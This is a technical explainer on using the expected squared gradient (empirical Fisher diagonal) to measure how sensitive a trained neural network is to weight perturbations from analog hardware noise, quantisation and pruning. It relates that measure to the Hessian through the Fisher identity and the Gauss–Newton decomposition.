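# The expected squared gradient as a measure of how sensitive a trained network is to changes in its weights

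## What happens to a trained network when its weights change slightly?

The expected squared gradient estimates how much a trained neural network's performance depends on each weight keeping its exact value. Weights can change after training because chip designers store them in imperfect memory devices and engineers round or delete them to save space. A short calculation using calculus relates these changes to the resulting loss of performance. The expected squared gradient approximates one of the quantities in that calculation and takes little compute.

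### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. For an input x with a known correct label, the per-example loss ℓ(x; w) measures how badly a network with weights w does on that example. In classification, ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The average loss L(w) is the mean of ℓ over a dataset. Training lowers it by changing the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss.

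The derivative of L with respect to weight i, written gᵢ, is the slope of the loss along that weight, meaning the rise in loss per unit of change in the weight while the others stay fixed. The n slopes together form the gradient. A second derivative measures curvature, the rate at which a slope changes. There is one for every pair of weights, written Hᵢⱼ, which gives the change in the slope along weight i per unit of change in weight j. These n × n numbers form the Hessian matrix, H. Its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ are the curvatures along single weights, and their sum is the trace, tr(H). The off-diagonal entries measure interactions between weights. A solution with low curvature is called "flat" and one with high curvature "sharp". The distinction also appears in theories of why some networks do better than others on new data.

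### What disturbs the weights

Ordinary processors fetch weights from memory before multiplying by them. Analog compute-in-memory chips avoid this step by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device, so that the currents through the devices perform the multiplication. The conductances never exactly match the intended values. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) names programming noise (errors in writing the value), read noise (errors in reading it back) and drift of the stored value over time. In the paper's simulation of a resistive memory one day after programming, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B/16 dropped from 84.5% to 37.4%. Part of that drop came from the low-precision converters that digitise each array's output, rather than from errors in the weights.

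Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, calibrated a noise model against measurements on flash-memory chips. Each weight receives a Gaussian error with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with the weight's size. Each chip has one random draw of these errors, which stays fixed through all its computations. At a noise level of about 15% of each weight's size, the language model Llama-3 8B solved 51% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 75%.

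Errors of this kind are small for any one weight and random in sign. However, drift in phase-change memory is partly systematic, because it weakens the outputs of an array together. The systematic part is easy to correct, and Karfakis and Gupta do so by restoring the average scale with a single gain factor.

Broken memory cells cause much larger changes. As memory arrays age, some cells get stuck at zero or at a saturated high value, and no later update can correct them (Khan, Han and Sengupta, 2026, *STAR*). *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* (2025) quotes figures for fabricated arrays in which 1.75% of cells were stuck at zero and 9.04% at one.

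In *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays*, Borders, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) compare the effects of small variations in many weights and large errors in a few. They built 36 chips, each with 20,000 magnetic memory elements, for a small digit-recognition network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. An electrically shorted element changed such a weight to a value between 10 and 80. In the median chip, 99.2% of the elements worked, but some chips had a classification error above 10%, compared with 4% in software. When the researchers replaced the defective elements with average working ones in their calculations, the error fell to 4.3%. Ordinary variation among working elements therefore added about 0.3 percentage points to the error, and a few shorted elements caused the rest of the increase.

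Engineers change weights deliberately when they round or prune them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a nearby permitted value. If neighbouring values lie a step d apart, the error lies between −d/2 and d/2. The derivation in *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) treats these errors as independent and uniform over that range, which gives them mean zero and variance d²/12. Dropping one bit roughly doubles d and so roughly quadruples the variance. The randomness is a modelling convenience, since ordinary rounding always takes a given weight to the same value. Pruning sets weights to zero, a change of exactly −wᵢ, and is not random either, because the engineer chooses which weights to remove.

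### From a change in the weights to a change in the loss

Write δᵢ for the change in weight i. The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near the trained weights by a slope term and a curvature term:

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

The omitted terms shrink with the cube of the perturbation or faster. Halving every δᵢ cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the largest omitted term to an eighth, so the approximation improves as the changes get smaller.

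The first sum is zero at a minimum of the loss, because if any slope gᵢ were not zero, a small enough step against it would lower the loss. Real training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and *VisionMX* (2026) cautions that pretraining alone does not guarantee zero slopes. *Q-PACE* (Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2026) drops the sum for a different reason. If the weight changes δᵢ are random noise that averages to zero, then gᵢδᵢ also averages to zero, whatever the slope. This holds only on average over many draws of the noise. A single chip has one fixed draw, so the first sum can still raise or lower its loss if the slopes at the trained weights are not zero.

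Now suppose that the δᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance s². For two different weights, the product δᵢδⱼ averages to zero, so every off-diagonal entry of H drops out. For a single weight, δᵢ² averages to s². What remains is

E[L(w + δ)] − L(w) ≈ ½ s² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = ½ s² tr(H)

Volkova and colleagues derive the same expression with a separate noise variance for each layer, and use it to decide which layers of a language model need more bits.

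If a network has just two weights, with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and noise of standard deviation 0.1 (variance 0.01) is added to both, the first weight adds ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05 to the expected loss and the second adds ½ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The total is 0.0505, and 99% of it comes from the first weight. The noise on the second weight would have to be ten times larger, with a standard deviation of 1, to do as much harm as the noise on the first. A per-weight measure is useful in practice because it shows which weights need the most precision.

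Noise in real devices is seldom equal across weights. The general formula for the expected change in loss is ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. *LOTION* (2025) gives this formula for randomised rounding, and it is exact when the loss is purely quadratic. Feng and colleagues simulate noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|, for which the formula becomes ½ σ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². A large weight with moderate curvature can then contribute more to the expected change than a small weight with high curvature.

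When changes to the weights are correlated, the off-diagonal entries affect the expected loss again. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and the interaction between them is 0.9. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 on average. Increasing both weights by 0.1 raises it by 0.019, while increasing one and decreasing the other by the same amount raises it by only 0.001. The trace is the same in all three cases. The trace formula is therefore a poor fit for uncorrected drift, which shifts many weights together, even when the shift is tiny.

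In a large network, the direction of a change can matter far more than this. In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) took VGG-11, an image classifier with 91% accuracy, and changed its weights by a fixed total distance that moved the average weight by less than one millionth. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 91% when the direction was random, but fell to 13% when they chose the direction using a matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs, which is related to H.

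The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) notes that most of them lie near zero in trained networks. A random step of length r raises the loss by about ½ r² tr(H)/n, where tr(H)/n is the average curvature. A step of the same length along the sharpest direction raises it by ½ r² times the largest eigenvalue, which can be orders of magnitude greater than the average. A low trace therefore means that random noise raises the loss only slightly, but it offers little protection against an unlucky or malicious choice of direction.

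The expansion also requires the changes in the weights to be small. Analog noise and fine rounding usually meet this condition. *VisionMX* notes that the approximation can fail when rounding is coarse, or when a change carries the network across a kink in its activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between layers), where second derivatives do not exist. A shorted element that turns a weight of 1 into 50 is far too large a change for the expansion. Curvature at the trained weights might still help to rank which shorts would do the most harm, but this would have to be tested by experiment because the calculus no longer supports it.

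### Optimal Brain Damage

This reasoning goes back to 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla used it in *Optimal Brain Damage* to decide which weights to delete. They estimated the effect of each deletion from the Taylor expansion, which avoided removing every weight in turn and evaluating the loss again. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, which removes the slopes, and that the loss is nearly quadratic, which removes the higher terms. They also assumed that deleting several weights changes the loss by the sum of the changes from deleting each alone. This assumption, the diagonal approximation, removes the off-diagonal entries of H. Deleting weight i means δᵢ = −wᵢ, so the estimated change in loss, which they called the weight's saliency, is ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

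Their test case was a network for reading handwritten postcode digits, with about 2,600 free parameters. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies matched the actual rise in loss well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. Beyond that point the loss rose more than predicted, which they attributed to the interactions and higher-order terms they had neglected. When they retrained the network after the deletions, it could lose 60% of its weights and perform almost as well as before.

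In an early objection, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* disputed the assumption that H is diagonal. Their alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the interactions between weights and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each deletion. More recent evidence supports their view of H. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found that even a less drastic simplification, which keeps interactions within blocks of weights but discards those between blocks, can produce errors as large as the quantity it approximates. This is a real problem for pruning but much less of one for independent noise, where the contributions of the off-diagonal entries average out even if the entries themselves are not zero.

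### Why the Hessian is hard to get

H has n² entries. That is about 6.5 million for the 1989 digit-recognition network, and 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for a language model with 8 billion weights, which is more than anyone could store.

The trace formula needs only the n diagonal entries, but computing them exactly typically takes work that grows with the square of the network's size. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*) explain that this is because the curvature at one layer depends on interactions between units in later layers. Le Cun and colleagues had a procedure that took about as much computation as the gradient. Becker and Le Cun described a method of this type in 1989, and Elsayed and colleagues say it needs little computation because it ignores those interactions, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

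Another method uses only gradients to multiply H by a vector v, without forming H. It computes the gradient at two points, reached by moving the weights slightly along v and slightly in the opposite direction, then divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. Granziol and Juarev did this for language models with up to 100 billion parameters, using about two gradient computations per product. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates that computing the same product by automatic differentiation takes about as much compute as three gradient computations.

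These products make the trace practical to estimate. If each entry of a vector z is +1 or −1 at random, the sum Σᵢ zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ equals tr(H) on average. Each term zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ also equals Hᵢᵢ on average, but any single draw includes weight i's interactions with every other weight. Elsayed and colleagues found that estimates of this kind were still poor after 50 draws, on a network with only three hidden layers of 32 units. The diagonal entries can be computed exactly with one product per weight, but at one second per product, 8 billion weights would take about 250 years.

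Q-PACE adds noise to one layer at a time and measures how much the loss rises, so it needs no derivatives. This works well for a few hundred layers but is infeasible for individual weights.

First derivatives are much easier to compute. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training, computes all n slopes at once, using about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network. Methods for compressing large language models already use this. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), for instance, replaces the Hessian, which is too large to compute at that scale, with a matrix of averaged products of gradients. If the gradients are taken with respect to the weights, the diagonal of such a matrix is the expected squared gradient.

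## What exactly does the expected squared gradient measure?

The expected squared gradient of a weight is the average, over examples, of the squared slope of the loss on each example. It directly measures, without second derivatives, how much the loss on an individual example typically changes when noise disturbs the weight, whether or not the average loss gets worse. It also serves as a substitute for curvature that takes little compute.

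### The definition

Borders and colleagues, who built the magnetic-memory chips, define the sensitivity of a network to a weight w as

I(w) = ⟨ (∂ℓ(x; W)/∂w)² ⟩ₓ

W stands for all the network's weights, w for one of them, and x for a single input, such as an image of a digit. The derivative is the slope of the per-example loss ℓ along w. The angle brackets mean an average over inputs with W held fixed. Ideally the average covers every input the network might receive, weighted by how often each occurs. In practice it is a mean over a dataset, and Borders and colleagues used their training images.

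The network's weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, but the derivative treats w as a continuous number. This makes sense for a chip, where a device meant to represent 1 might actually represent 0.97.

We write g(x) for ∂ℓ(x; W)/∂w. If w connects two units of the network, g(x) is the product of the activation entering the weight and the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. I(w) is therefore the average of the product of the squared activation and the squared slope. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) gives this form for the layers of a language model. I(w) is zero if the activation entering the weight is always zero, or if the receiving unit has no effect on the loss. It is large when a strong activation and a steep slope occur on the same examples.

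### Why it is positive at a minimum

At a minimum of the average loss, the average of g(x) is zero for every weight. The squares of g(x) can't cancel, because none of them is negative. Suppose a dataset has three examples, and the slopes along one weight are 2, −1 and −1. A small increase in the weight raises the loss on the first example and lowers it on the other two, and to first order these changes add up to zero. The expected squared gradient is the mean of the squared slopes, (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. For another weight with slopes 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the average slope is also zero, but the expected squared gradient is about 0.007, which is 300 times smaller.

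To see where the positive value comes from, write g(x) as its average ḡ plus a deviation d(x) that averages to zero. The square is ḡ² + 2ḡd(x) + d(x)², and the middle term averages to zero, which leaves

I(w) = ḡ² + Var[g(x)]

The expected squared gradient is the squared mean gradient plus the variance of the gradient across examples. At a minimum of the loss, the mean gradient is zero, so only the variance remains. *BackPACK* (2019), a software library that extracts extra quantities from backpropagation, uses this identity to compute the variance by subtracting the squared mean from the mean square.

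The same decomposition holds for the whole matrix C, which has I(w) on its diagonal. Machine-learning papers usually call C the empirical Fisher matrix. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) suggest that this name may be a "historical misnomer" and that "non-central second moment" of the gradient would describe it better. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) call C a noise matrix. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the gradient's variance across examples determines how much that estimate changes from batch to batch.

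We cannot tell from I(w) alone how much of its value comes from the mean slope and how much from the variance. Slopes of 3 and 3 on two examples give a value of 9, and so do slopes of 3 and −3. In the first case, slightly decreasing the weight would reduce the loss on both examples, so training has not finished. In the second, any small change that reduces the loss on one example increases it on the other. I(w) may therefore be high in a partly trained network only because the weight is not yet fully trained.

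The variance is also zero when a network fits every training example perfectly, as Kunstner and colleagues point out. Every g(x) is then zero, and so is I(w), although the curvature generally is not. For a network with one output and a squared-error loss, g(x) is the prediction error times the slope of the output with respect to w. If all the errors shrink tenfold while the slopes stay the same, I(w) falls a hundredfold. I(w) therefore depends on both how well the network fits the data and how strongly the weight affects the output.

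### How far individual losses move

Suppose noise adds δᵢ to each weight i. To first order, the loss on input x changes by

Δℓ(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(x)δᵢ

where gᵢ(x) is the slope of that input's loss along weight i. Squaring this sum gives a term gᵢ(x)²δᵢ² for each weight and a cross term gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)δᵢδⱼ for each pair. If the δᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance sᵢ², the cross terms average to zero over many draws of the noise. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

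E[(Δℓ)²] ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ² I(wᵢ)

If the noise added to the weights is small and uncorrelated between weights, the expected squared change in the loss on a single example is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's noise variance times its expected squared gradient. This holds even if the weights are not at a minimum, and it involves no second derivatives. If the noise is correlated between weights, the off-diagonal entries of C also contribute, and the sum becomes tr(CΣ), where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the noise.

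*DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for a network's outputs instead of its loss. Each weight contributes its noise variance times the average squared derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Xu treats rounding, where the changes to the weights are fixed instead of random. The average squared first-order change across tokens (the word fragments that a language model predicts) is then δᵀCδ, where δ lists the changes to all the weights.

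The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so a small change in the loss is about the same size as the relative change in that probability. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weight with slopes 2, −1 and −1 gives an expected squared change in the loss of 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, whose square root is about 0.014. A typical disturbance therefore causes a relative change of about 1.4% in the probability of the correct label, for example from 0.900 to 0.887 or 0.913. The calculation doesn't count shifts in probability between wrong labels, because they leave the loss unchanged.

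At a minimum, the expected rise in the average loss depends instead on curvature and equals ½ Σᵢ sᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. If the curvature along the same weight is also 2, the expected rise is ½ × 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0001, about 140 times smaller than the typical change on a single example. Raising the weight by 0.01 changes the three losses by about +0.02, −0.01 and −0.01, which cancel in the average and leave only the small curvature term. Halving the noise halves the typical individual change but cuts the average rise to a quarter, so the ratio between them doubles.

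Xu describes the same cancellation in trained language models, where the average gradient is close to zero but the losses on individual tokens can still change considerably.

Rounding a network's weights can similarly change its decisions while barely changing its accuracy. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded the weights of reward models, which score candidate answers so that a system can choose between them. For one model with about a billion weights, rounding to four bits changed the preferred answer in 119 of 2,985 pairs. Sixty of these choices went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. The changes seldom cancelled out this completely. In a smaller model under a cruder rounding method, 258 choices got worse and 110 got better, and accuracy fell by five percentage points.

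*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a larger case, in which rounding a 27-billion-parameter model to about four bits changed 1,000 of its decisions, or 3.2%. Of these, 436 got worse, but the number of correct answers changed by only six. Running the unrounded model on different software also changed about 155 decisions, so some of the 1,000 might not be due to rounding.

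Changes in decisions are a cruder signal than changes in loss, because a decision flips only if the disturbance exceeds the margin between the two options. Shewale and colleagues model rounding as Gaussian noise on the margin. If the original margin is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is about 16% when |m| = σ and 2% when |m| = 2σ. The variance σ² plays the same role for margins as Σᵢ sᵢ²I(wᵢ) does for losses.

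In all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method that they tested, at least 88.9% of the decisions that flipped had margins below 2σ, although the formula predicted too many flips overall. Under one of the methods, about 25% of the smallest model's decisions had margins that small, compared with 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The outputs of a network with wide margins can thus move a lot without changing many answers. I(w) provides information about how much the outputs move, but not about the margins.

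I(w) also doesn't show how the movement is distributed over examples. A weight with a slope of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has I(w) = 1, and so does a weight with a slope of +1 or −1 on every input. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the first weight shifts the loss by about 0.1 on 1% of inputs, while adding it to the second shifts the loss by about 0.01 on every input. If the rare inputs matter most, as they might in a medical application, it would be better to compute I(w) on them separately.

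A manufacturer who wants every chip to give the same answer to the same input needs I(w), because it measures how much individual outputs change when w changes. The curvature is the relevant quantity for predicting changes in the average quality of the answers. I(w) approximately equals the curvature along w under certain conditions, so using I(w) to predict a drop in average performance relies on those conditions.

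### Scores that resemble it

The word "sensitivity" has several meanings in this literature. *Sensitivity-LoRA* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "weight sensitivity" for the diagonal of the Hessian, and uses it to set how much capacity each weight matrix receives during fine-tuning. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (Bernier, 2001) gives an older measure, which is directly related to the rise in mean squared error when weights or inputs deviate from their intended values.

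Averaging the absolute gradient |g(x)| instead of its square also prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, but it can rank weights differently. Suppose one weight has slopes of 3, −3, 0 and 0 on four examples, and another has slopes of 2, −2, 2 and −2. The first has the larger mean square (4.5 against 4), but the second has the larger mean absolute value (2 against 1.5). Squaring gives more influence to the examples with the steepest slopes. It also suits independent noise in the weights, because the variances that different weights contribute add up, whereas average absolute changes do not.

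The squared average gradient, ḡ², is easy to compute by mistake. Standard training software returns the gradient of the average loss over a batch, and squaring it means averaging before squaring. At a minimum of the loss, the result over the full dataset is zero for every weight. For a random batch of B independently drawn examples, the expected result is ḡ² + Var[g(x)]/B, so a batch of 100 at such a minimum gives about a hundredth of I(w).

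The popular training algorithm Adam already stores a running average of squared batch gradients. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) cautions that the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix motivates this quantity but is not equivalent to it. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) examines whether the stored averages can still approximate the diagonal, since they are available after training without extra computation.

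The pruning score from Optimal Brain Damage, ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², depends on the weight's size as well as the curvature. A weight of 0.01 with curvature 10 scores 0.0005, and a weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 scores 0.2, so pruning would remove the smaller weight first. But noise of equal variance raises the average loss 100 times as much when added to the smaller weight as when added to the larger one. A weight can therefore be safe to delete, because deleting it changes its value so little, and still need precise storage if it is kept.

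*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) multiplies each gradient by its weight. It shows that the product, w·g(x), is the derivative of the loss with respect to log|w|, apart from a minus sign in the paper's definition. The product therefore measures sensitivity to percentage changes in the weight, whereas g(x) measures sensitivity to absolute changes. In the flash-memory model of Feng and colleagues, the standard deviation of the noise is a fixed fraction σ of the weight's size. With such noise, the weight's contribution to the expected squared change is σ²w²I(w), which is σ² times the mean square of w·g(x).

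In their experiments, zeroing about 1,500 weights chosen by this product in a 3-billion-parameter language model brought its scores close to zero on most of four benchmarks. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone did much less damage. The experiment does not directly test the formula for small noise, since setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%. The gradient rankings also used signed gradients instead of squared ones. Still, the results suggest that a gradient-based ranking can miss important weights when the disturbance is proportional to their size.

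A network's sensitivity to its weights is different from its sensitivity to its input. For a network that computes the single product wx, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight is x, and the derivative with respect to the input is w. If w = 0.01 and x = 100, the squared derivatives are 10,000 and 0.0001, so a small error in the weight changes the output far more than an equal error in the input. Han and colleagues' formula for the variance of the output has one term for noise in the inputs and another for noise in the weights. Thomas and colleagues discuss input sensitivity as a proposed predictor of how well a network will perform on new data.

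### Units and scaling

I(w) has units of loss² per weight², while curvature has units of loss per weight². Multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies curvature by c and I(w) by c². For example, measuring the loss in bits (base-2 logarithms) instead of using natural logarithms multiplies curvature by 1.44 and I(w) by 2.08. The two can therefore be equal only at a particular scale of the loss, and the usual equality between them requires natural logarithms.

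I(w) also depends on the units of the weight. Suppose a chip represents a weight of 1 by a conductance of 50 microsiemens. A change of one microsiemens then changes the weight by 0.02, so the slope per microsiemens is 50 times smaller and its square is 2,500 times smaller. An I(w) of 2 becomes 0.0008 in the new units, although the network hasn't changed. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 microsiemens in the conductance, so its variance goes from 0.0001 to 0.25. The variance times I(w) is 0.0002 in both units. Only this product has a direct physical meaning, and we can compare the damage to different weights using I(w) alone only if the noise on them is comparable.

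Some changes of scale alter a network's weights but not its outputs. AWQ, one of the rounding methods that Xu analyses, multiplies selected columns of a weight matrix by a factor before rounding and divides the activations entering them by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the slopes along those weights halve and I(w) falls to a quarter. If the rounding step stays the same, their contribution to the expected squared change also falls to a quarter. The gain is smaller when the enlarged weights require a coarser step for all the weights that share it. On a chip whose noise is proportional to the size of each weight, there would be no gain, because the noise variance would rise fourfold as the sensitivity fell. Critics also object to using I(w) to predict which networks will do well on new data, because networks with identical outputs can have such different values of it.

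## Why can a squared first derivative stand in for curvature?

The squared slope is connected to curvature for the usual losses because these losses are negative logarithms of probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible labels add up to one. In general, the slope of a function at a point, squared or not, is usually no guide to its curvature there. A steep straight line, for example, has no curvature. Borders and colleagues write that their sensitivity "describes the loss curvature" but don't derive the connection. Applying this connection to a real network also requires assumptions about how well the network fits its data.

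### A model with one weight

A logistic regression model with a single weight w and an input that is always 1 predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and label 0 with probability 1 − p. At w = 0.847, p is 0.7.

The loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Its slope along w is p − 1 = −0.3 for label 1 and p = 0.7 for label 0. The curvature, or second derivative, is p(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both labels.

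Suppose 70% of the labels in the data are 1. The mean slope is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the model is at a minimum. The mean squared slope is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which equals the curvature.

If 80% of the labels were 1 and the model still predicted 0.7, the mean squared slope would be 0.17, and with 60% it would be 0.25. The curvature would be 0.21 in both cases, so the equality depends on the predicted probability matching the real one.

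### The Fisher identity

The same equality holds for any model that assigns probabilities to labels, as long as the labels come from the model itself. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the network gives to label y on input x, so that the loss is ℓ = −ln p(y|x). Whatever the weights are,

Σ_y p(y|x) = 1

The probabilities p of all the labels y sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the derivative of that sum with respect to any weight w is zero: Σ_y ∂p/∂w = 0. The slope of the loss is g = −(1/p) ∂p/∂w, so ∂p/∂w = −pg and therefore Σ_y p g = 0. This means that if we draw labels at random from the network's own predictions, the slope of the loss averages to zero.

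Differentiating a second time gives Σ_y ∂²p/∂w² = 0. The second derivative of the loss is

∂²ℓ/∂w² = g² − (1/p) ∂²p/∂w²

To average this over labels drawn from the model, multiply each term by p and sum over y. The last term becomes Σ_y ∂²p/∂w², which is zero. What remains is

E_model[∂²ℓ/∂w²] = E_model[g²]

This is the Fisher identity. The right-hand side, averaged over inputs, is that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, F. Repeating the algebra with two different weights gives the off-diagonal entries.

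*A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) points out that because the average slope is zero, F is a true covariance of the gradients, with no mean to subtract. The same is not true of the empirical Fisher matrix, C, away from a minimum.

The identity doesn't require a minimum of the loss, because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero at every setting of the weights. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) derives the identity from the mistaken premise that the expected log-probability itself is zero at a minimum.

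The identity requires the loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability. Squared error qualifies because ½(y − f)² is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean f and variance 1. More generally, according to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014), a loss can be turned into a probability model if e^(−loss), summed or integrated over all possible labels, has the same finite total for every output of the network. For other losses, *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) describes the mean squared gradient as only a proxy for Fisher information.

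### The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian

The Hessian, H, averages the second derivative of the loss over labels in the data, whereas F averages it over labels drawn from the model. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) shows that this is the only difference between the two matrices. It has no effect in the one-weight model, because the second derivative is 0.21 for either label, but in a deep network the second derivative depends on the label.

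To see how much, separate the network from the loss. Let z be the network's raw output. For a classifier, this means the scores before the softmax function converts them into probabilities, so that softmax counts as part of the loss. With a single output, the chain rule gives

∂²ℓ/∂w² = ℓ″(z) (∂z/∂w)² + ℓ′(z) ∂²z/∂w²

The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, multiplies the curvature of the loss with respect to the output by the squared slope of the output with respect to the weight. The second term multiplies the residual, ℓ′(z), by the curvature of the output. For squared error, the residual is the prediction minus the target. Softmax classification has one residual per label, equal to the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct label and the predicted probability itself for the others, and the second term becomes a sum over the labels.

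For both losses, ℓ″(z) is the same whatever the label is. It is 1 for squared error and p(1 − p) for a classifier with two labels. With more labels it is a matrix, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. The Gauss–Newton part is therefore the same for data labels and model labels. If we draw the labels from the model, the residuals average to zero and the second term disappears. The Fisher identity makes the average of the left-hand side equal to F, so F is exactly the Gauss–Newton part of H:

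H = F + average of (residual × curvature of the output)

Suppose a network outputs w², with w = 1 and squared-error loss. The output's slope and curvature are both 2, and the Gauss–Newton part is the slope squared, which is 4. If the target is 0.9, the residual is 0.1, the remainder is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the full curvature is 4.2, so F is about 5% too low. If the target is 0, the remainder is 2 and the full curvature is 6, but F is still 4.

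Kunstner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the curvature of each output is at most β in any direction, the largest absolute eigenvalue of H − F is at most β times the sum of the absolute residuals, averaged over examples. Their printed statement squares this eigenvalue, but their proof gives the bound without the square. When the residuals are zero, as at the optimal point for the regression tasks in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025), H and F are equal.

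The remainder can also vanish when none of the residuals is small, because positive and negative residuals can cancel. If the labels at each input occur with the probabilities that the network predicts, the residuals at that input average to zero and H equals F. In the one-weight model, the residuals of −0.3 and 0.7 would then occur with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an average of zero.

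In some architectures, the remainder is zero on the diagonal. Many networks use ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In a plain feed-forward ReLU network, the output changes linearly with any single weight until some unit switches on or off. The curvature of the output along that weight is therefore zero wherever it exists, and Hᵢᵢ equals Fᵢᵢ however large the residuals are. The remainder can still be nonzero off the diagonal, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. For example, the mixed second derivative of the output w₁w₂x with respect to w₁ and w₂ is x. Martens is therefore wrong to extend the equality to the whole of H.

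Both cases occur in the digit-recognition network of Borders and colleagues. Its second-layer weights enter the scores linearly, so their diagonal entries of H and F are equal. Its first-layer weights pass through a smooth tanh function, and their remainder can be nonzero. The researchers computed sensitivities for these first-layer weights.

### Replacing the model's labels with real ones

I(w) is a diagonal entry of C, which averages the same squared slopes as F but over real labels. If the network's predicted label probabilities match the real ones at every input, the two averages are the same apart from sampling error. In that case, as Thomas and colleagues note, H, F and C are all equal.

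Kunstner and colleagues state two conditions for C to approximate F at the end of training. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true probabilities, and there must be enough data for training to find it. A dataset typically contains one label per input rather than the full distribution of labels, so a small sample can give a poor estimate of F even if the network's probabilities are correct. In *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of classifiers that infer emotions from brain recordings, C approximated F well only with about 500 examples or more.

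High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's predicted probabilities to match the true ones. A network that predicts 0.5 for a fair coin matches them perfectly but is right only half the time. Another could classify every training image correctly while giving the right label a probability of only 0.7. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) equates H with F on the grounds that large networks can classify their training examples perfectly, but perfect classification doesn't by itself guarantee this match.

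Di Carlo and colleagues use squared gradients to estimate the trace of H for image classifiers, and assume the network is "well-calibrated". Calibration usually means predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The derivation requires more than this, because a network can be too confident on some inputs and too cautious on others and still be calibrated on average.

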